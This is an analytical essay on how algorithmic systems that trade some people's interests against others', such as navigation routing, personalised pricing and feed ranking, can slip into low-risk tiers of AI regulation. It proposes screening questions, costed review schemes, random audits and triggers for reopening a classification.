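| **Driving:** Uber's crash in Tempe | Engineers weighed false alarms but apparently not people crossing away from a crossing | Partly considered |

"Missed" is the wrong word for about half of these cases. Ignorance doesn't explain Uber's fares in Sydney, or why Facebook dropped a plan in 2019 to stop rewarding anger. Incentives better explain Facebook's decision, and perhaps Instacart's tests of how large a charge customers would accept. But the Facebook warning was about spam and abuse rather than political parties changing their message, so it was less prophetic than it now looks.

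The explanations based on metrics and the unit of assessment fit Amazon and the navigation companies better. But some of the unforeseen problems were foreseeable. The segregation of American cities was well known in 2016, and Uber's engineers must have seen people cross roads outside crosswalks. The gap between political parties on Twitter would have been much harder to predict, since even the researchers who measured it couldn't explain it.

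The evidence about warnings is also uneven. We know what Facebook's staff said because one of them leaked the documents, and we know about Uber's one-second delay because a woman died and a federal agency investigated. There has been no comparable disclosure about Amazon or Waze, so someone there may have raised the issue before launch without the public knowing.

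## What criteria would resist misclassification, and who should apply them?

Before launching same-day delivery, Amazon could have asked which neighbourhoods the service would leave out, but no AI rule required it to. Governments and researchers have written several lists of questions for judging automated systems. Most of these lists concentrate on how much harm a system could do, and few cover whose interests it puts first.

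### Criteria that already exist

Article 7 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission eleven criteria for deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. Some suit value-laden decisions well, such as whether the harm could "disproportionately affect a particular group of persons", whether people can reasonably opt out, whether the organisation using the system has much more power than they do, and whether anyone can easily reverse the result. A navigation app would raise concerns under at least two of these, because it concentrates extra traffic on particular streets, and the residents can't opt out.

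But the Commission applies the criteria only to new uses within the eight existing areas, and grocery pricing doesn't seem to belong to any of them. A provider deciding whether its own product is high-risk never has to apply the criteria.

One criterion covers benefits "for individuals, groups, or society at large", so the Commission must consider gains as well as harms, but it isn't required to check whether the same people get both. If an app saved drivers 1,000 hours a day and made residents lose 900, it could be judged a modest success.

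Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which advised the federal government on data and algorithms, proposed a five-level scale, from Level 1 for systems with little or no potential for harm to Level 5 for systems that the state should wholly or partly ban. To judge severity, an assessor would consider the number of people affected, the total harm, and the harm to society as a whole, which may exceed the sum of individual harms. An assessor using this scale would find it hard to dismiss a 20-second delay that recurs 3 million times a day.

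The German scale also covers more software than the AI Act does. The Data Ethics Commission regarded AI as "merely one among many possible variants of an algorithmic system", so its scale would cover a program that sets prices by hand-written rules. The European Commission points out that not every automated decision-making system meets the AI Act's definition of AI, and a simple pricing program might not meet it.

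The scale leaves out trade-offs between people, but two of the German recommendations could expose them. Operators should describe their models clearly enough for supervisors to understand the "optimisation goals", and at Level 4 they may also have to publish the factors in a calculation and the weight of each. Such a publication requirement would have revealed that Facebook counted an angry reaction as five likes, if someone had placed the feed at Level 4.

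The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. Organisations that follow it study the setting in which a system will be used, consult people the system may affect, assess the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and plan how to reduce that harm. They rate each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. These criteria again measure harm, but consultation gives residents or customers a chance to object to a trade-off that the assessors hadn't noticed.

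In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue that the AI Act's areas are too broad and that assessors should examine a particular system in particular scenarios. They borrow from climate research the idea that risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how well anyone can respond. They then apply a proportionality test, like those constitutional courts use, to compare the harm to one right or value with the gain to another.

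This is the only one of the four methods that directly addresses trade-offs, but these are between values, not necessarily between people. Two people can have competing claims to the same value. For example, a cyclist and the occupant of a self-driving car both want to be safe, so weighing safety against efficiency doesn't settle where in the lane the car should drive.

### The Commission's first review

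The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first yearly review of the high-risk list and shows how the Article 7 criteria work in practice. In summer 2025 the Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation. About 20 per cent suggested additions or extensions to the list. The Commission counted respondents who didn't comment on the question as considering the list adequate. The respondents included 150 companies but only five consumer organisations.

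Officials also sorted 3,791 incidents from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects them mostly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws that the Commission considered sufficient. About a tenth probably belonged to one of the Act's eight areas. Some of these matched no listed use, but the Commission added nothing to the list. It decided to keep monitoring several uses that respondents had raised, including tenant screening, motor insurance and debt collection.

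The Commission had reasons for caution, since the rules for listed uses hadn't taken effect and many member states thought changes would be premature. It also set a demanding threshold, under which a use must pose "a demonstrable and comparable risk" and public concern is not enough.

This method can work when a harm is severe and visible. The same review found that the Act's list of banned practices might not cover AI that generates child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Union banned such systems in July 2026. But a routing change that delays 100,000 people by two minutes a day is unlikely to make the news, so it probably won't enter the database, and a review that relies on recorded incidents will find no evidence against it.

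### Six questions to ask before launch

One way to screen for value-laden decisions is to ask directly about the trade-off. The following questions combine parts of the existing criteria with the agreed-facts test, though no law uses them in this form.

1. Would people who agree on the facts still disagree about what the system should do?
2. Does the system trade one person's interests against another's?
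3. Does it affect third parties?
4. What is the total effect of all its decisions, and on whom does it concentrate?
5. Can the people affected leave or object?
6. Would changing one setting move costs from one group to another?

The last question is the easiest to test. Engineers can run the software twice on the same data with different settings and compare who gains and who loses.

The table applies the questions to one example of each kind of decision and to three controls, which are systems that a good screen should not flag. The answers are illustrative judgments, not findings by any regulator.

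| Decision | 1. Disagreement? | 2. Trade-off? | 3. Third parties? | 4. Total and concentration | 5. Leave or object? | 6. One setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing:** a navigation app | Yes | Drivers and residents | Yes | Large, on streets near busy roads | Not easily | Yes |
| **Pricing:** personalised prices | Yes | Seller and customers, and some customers and others | Few | Large, on people who compare prices least | Only if they know and have another seller | Yes |
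| **Ranking:** a social media feed | Yes | Some people who post and others | Yes | Large, but hard to locate | Users can, others can't | Yes |
| **Driving:** position in the lane | Yes | Cyclist and occupant | Yes | Some injuries, mostly to cyclists | Cyclists can't | Yes |
| **Control:** finding duplicate files | No | No | No | Small | Yes | No |
| **Control:** compressing images | Hardly | No | Rarely | Large saving, thinly spread | Usually | Rarely |
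| **Control:** a warehouse robot's path with nobody present | No | No | No | Small, on the owner | No one to object | No |

A regulator could flag a system if the answer to the first question is yes and at least two of the other answers are troubling. That rule flags all four kinds of decision and none of the controls. This is weak evidence that it works, because it is easy to write questions that fit cases whose outcomes are already known, and the controls are easy to classify. The same rule would flag a lift that minimises the average wait, since people could disagree about it, it trades some passengers' time against others', and one setting changes who waits. To exclude the lift, the regulator would need to set a minimum size for the total effect, which is another value judgment.

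### Where the questions go wrong

A provider can answer no to the first question by describing its aim so broadly that everybody shares it, for example as "helping people get where they're going". A better version would require the provider to write down the strongest objection an informed opponent would make to the current setting.

A regulator who reads the second question literally will flag too much, because every price moves money from a buyer to a seller. For ordinary shop prices, a more useful question would be whether the system treats some customers better than others.

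Asking about third parties would have missed several of the clearest cases. The people who lost out from Amazon's delivery map, Instacart's price tests and Uber's fares in Sydney were mostly customers or would-be customers. The question should therefore be used only to raise concern about a system, never to clear one.

A provider may not know enough before launch to answer question four. Twitter, for example, could hardly have predicted which parties its ranking would amplify. The first half of the question also gives the wrong answer for image compression, because software that shrinks billions of photographs saves a huge amount of storage in total. Only the second half, about concentration, shows that nobody in particular is harmed much.

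A provider could also choose a unit that makes its system look better, such as the average trip. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring probability estimates under several interpretations, since no single interpretation suits every case. The same approach would work here, with the provider reporting the effect per decision, the total effect, and the effect on the worst-affected group.

Asking whether people can leave is misleading when they don't know what is happening. Instacart's customers were free to shop elsewhere, but most didn't know that other people were seeing lower prices, so they didn't know they had a reason to leave.

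The question about settings works badly when no single setting produces the outcome. Amazon's map came from several ordinary criteria applied to segregated cities. Its engineers could have adjusted the maximum distance from a warehouse without noticing a racial disparity, unless they also compared the neighbourhoods the service covered with those it left out.

Even the control cases can involve value judgments, depending on how people use them. Heavy compression of medical scans saves a hospital money but might blur a small tumour, so the compression setting trades cost against patients' health. A robot in a warehouse with no people may fetch the nearest goods first, so customers who ordered something from the back always wait longer.

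### What a screen would cost

The main objection to a broader test is that it would flag too many harmless systems. Suppose the lowest tier contains 1,000 systems, 30 of which are misclassified, and the test correctly flags 24 of those 30 (80 per cent) but also wrongly flags 97 of the other 970 (10 per cent). Only about one in five of the 121 flagged systems would be misclassified, and the test would still miss six that are.

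The result depends heavily on how many systems are in the wrong tier to begin with, a number that nobody knows.

| Wrongly placed, of 1,000 | Caught | Harmless systems flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |

If every flagged system had to meet the full high-risk duties, at a hypothetical €200,000 each, the 121 companies would pay €24.2 million, or about €1 million for every misclassified system the screen caught. Of that total, €19.4 million would fall on the 97 companies that were wrongly flagged. Critics of a broad strict tier are right to reject a rule with those costs.

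A short second review would be much cheaper. Someone outside the product team could spend a day or two writing a note on what the system maximises, who gains and who loses at the current setting, which alternative the team considered, and why it chose the current setting. At €2,000 each, 121 notes would cost €242,000, or about €10,000 for every wrongly placed system caught. Companies would also have to answer the six questions for all 1,000 systems, which would add €300,000 at €300 per system.

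The second look would also remove many false alarms. If it confirmed 90 per cent of the systems that deserved attention and 10 per cent of those that didn't, about 22 of the first group and 10 of the second would remain, so roughly two-thirds of the flags would be right. This assumes that the second assessor makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both work from the same description by the product team.

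A second look may also suit the problem better than the strict duties do, because the maker of tumour-detection software can meet all of those duties without justifying its rate of false alarms. A one-page justification of that rate would help here too and add little to the cost of the other paperwork.

The note wouldn't settle whether the choice was right. Facebook could have written down its actual theory, that it valued emotional reactions because they showed strong feelings. But employees who disagreed could have disputed the stated reason, and a regulator would have known that the choice existed.

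### Who has to prove what

It makes sense for the provider to answer first, because it knows its own settings and can test them. But it also stands to lose from a troubling answer, so how much anyone can rely on what it writes depends on the rules on burden of proof.

Once a provider has documented and registered an exemption under the EU AI Act, authorities are responsible for challenging it. Under *Article 80*, an authority must evaluate the system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider it high-risk. This procedure covers only listed systems that a provider has exempted, so it can't be used to question the value choice in a system that was never listed.

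Under Article 80, a provider that deliberately evades the rules is also fined, while one that made an honest mistake gets time to comply and is fined only if it doesn't. This is fair to small companies with no legal department. But it gives companies a reason not to investigate too closely, since a record of internal doubts could make a mistake look deliberate.

One remedy is to penalise a missing answer more heavily than a wrong one. The provider would have to answer the six questions in writing, name the group that loses most, and describe one alternative that it rejected. It wouldn't have to prove that its system is harmless, which is often impossible. An authority can check fairly quickly whether the document exists and whether it names a group.

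Companies could still game this rule by writing the same vague answer for every product, naming "some users" as the losers, or rejecting an alternative nobody would want. Publishing the notes would make this riskier, because rivals, journalists and the people affected could compare them with what the product does. But publication might also reveal trade secrets or help spammers exploit a ranking formula, so some details would have to go only to the regulator. The Data Ethics Commission proposed a compromise of this kind, in which journalists and researchers could get certain information about a system even if it hadn't affected them personally, with safeguards for the operator.

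Privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, but companies now have a weaker case for saying this stops them from checking whether costs fall mainly on one ethnic group. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union extended this permission to organisations that make or use other AI systems, in exceptional cases where using the data is strictly necessary.

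### Checking the low tier at random

Regulators mostly look where someone has complained or where they already expect trouble. Neither method finds a problem that its victims can't see, but checking a random sample of low-tier systems would.

If 3 per cent of those systems are in the wrong tier, a random check of 100 will find three on average. The chance of finding none is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The results would also give a rough first estimate of how common misclassification is. Three cases in 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent.

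Random checks work better with light duties than with heavy ones. Suppose a regulator checks 1 per cent of systems a year, a check always exposes a false answer, and the fine for a false answer is €2 million. The expected fine is then €20,000. A company that cares only about money would lie to avoid duties costing €200,000, but not to avoid a note costing €2,000.

If each check took an inspector two weeks, 100 checks a year would occupy four or five people. Most of the systems checked would be correctly placed, which can look like waste to a legislator setting the regulator's budget. Given the evidence that inspections may do little for compliance, the checks might be more valuable for the information they produce than for deterrence.

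Drawing the sample would also be hard. The EU database will include exempted systems but not those whose providers think the list doesn't cover them at all. A regulator could sample from app stores, public contracts and companies' own product lists, although each source would miss some systems. A company might also change its settings when it knows an inspector is coming, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests. A dated record of past settings would make that harder.

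### Governments that buy software

Public bodies can ask the six questions before they sign a contract, when the system is still easy to change. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who study law and technology at the University of California, Berkeley, make the case for this in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). They argue that agencies treat machine learning systems as ordinary purchases even when the design includes policy choices. The public then has no say in those choices, and the agency may rely entirely on the seller's expertise. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to deliberate openly about those choices and to buy systems whose reasoning officials can question.

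For example, if a buyer at the benefits office that handles complete forms first asked whether one setting shifted burdens between groups, the office would learn which applicants would wait longer. It could then decide whether that was fair instead of accepting the seller's default.

This approach needs no new risk tier, but it requires expertise that a small town may not have. Sellers can also avoid responsibility by making every setting adjustable, so that they can say the customer chose the setting while the customer says it came with the product. Contracts could require the seller to list the settings that affect different groups and have a named official approve each one. Even then, government buyers can ask questions only about software they pay for, which excludes Facebook's feed.

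### A say for the people affected

The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers can end up making government policy without the usual safeguards. American agencies normally have to announce a new rule and let the public comment on it. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system while translating policy into code, and the public had no chance to comment on them. Citron's proposals include recording the rules behind each decision, testing systems thoroughly, opening their code to inspection, and letting the public take part in building the systems. Citron also thinks agencies shouldn't automate a policy that has never gone through proper rule-making.

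Many of Colorado's errors were technical, because the code contradicted existing rules. But Citron's argument is at least as strong when the written rules leave a choice open. If the law doesn't specify who waits longest for a benefit, whoever orders the queue is making a choice that the public might have wanted to discuss.

Due process limits governments, so it gives people no rights against Waze or Instacart. Lawmakers could still require large companies to consult people before making a change that shifts burdens between groups. A small panel of drivers and residents from affected streets could comment on a routing policy within a few weeks, though this would delay the policy's benefits.

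Consultation also favours people who have time to take part. In Boston, parents who opposed the new school times protested loudly, while teenagers who would have gained an hour's sleep were much less visible. A company could also choose sympathetic participants or ask them only about minor details. Choosing participants at random from those affected would help, if the company doesn't define "those affected" too narrowly. A navigation company that consulted only its users, for example, would hear mostly from drivers.

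### When to reopen a classification

A correct classification can become wrong as circumstances change. An app with a hundred users doesn't change a city's traffic, and a robot's path affects nobody only while the warehouse is empty. At least four kinds of event could prompt a review of the classification.

| Event | Example | How a company might avoid it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger scale | A navigation app gains ten times as many drivers | Divide the product into several apps | Count all products that share the software |
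| New people affected | Staff start working near the robot | Call the change a temporary trial | Include trials |
| Complaints | Residents report new traffic | Make the complaint form hard to find | Let councils and regulators collect complaints |
| A changed objective | Facebook gives reactions new weights | Make many small changes | Compare with the last version reviewed |

The AI Act already reopens some classifications. If someone changes a low-tier system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, the strict duties apply. A high-risk system also needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell when such a modification has occurred.

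In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority, aiming to save as many years of life as possible. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups. Accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists that it is still the same system. Many doctors disagree and want a costly reassessment.

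Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, the requirements that define how it should work, and how well it meets them. The new age constraints change the requirements, so the hospital has a different system unless the original documents provided for such a change. This criterion fits the value choice well, because the software predicts as accurately as before but gives priority to different patients.

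Facebook's new weights in 2018 would be harder to judge by this test, because the feed's function, choosing posts for people to read, stayed the same. The new weights would count as a change in requirements only if the company had already written down what the weights were for. A rule about changed objectives therefore needs a record of the old objective, which the note from a second look would supply.

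Reopening would also be expensive for a company that adjusts its ranking every week. It would need 52 notes a year at a total cost of €104,000, more than half the hypothetical cost of the full high-risk duties. It would make more sense to repeat the test in the sixth question automatically and require a new note only when the results show that burdens have shifted between groups by more than an agreed amount.

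The public can also easily abuse complaints. Some Los Angeles residents reported fake crashes to keep Waze drivers away, and a determined neighbourhood could send hundreds of complaints about a trivial change. A regulator could treat complaints as a reason to look at the traffic data, without assuming that the street with the most complaints has the biggest problem.

The EU instead reviews its list on a fixed schedule. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider new uses every year, but to review the eight areas only by August 2028 and every four years after that. If a new kind of decision outside those areas became common in late 2028, the Commission would not have to review the areas again until 2032. It can propose a change to the law sooner if it sees a need, and a sharp rise in a system's use or in complaints about it could prompt such a proposal.
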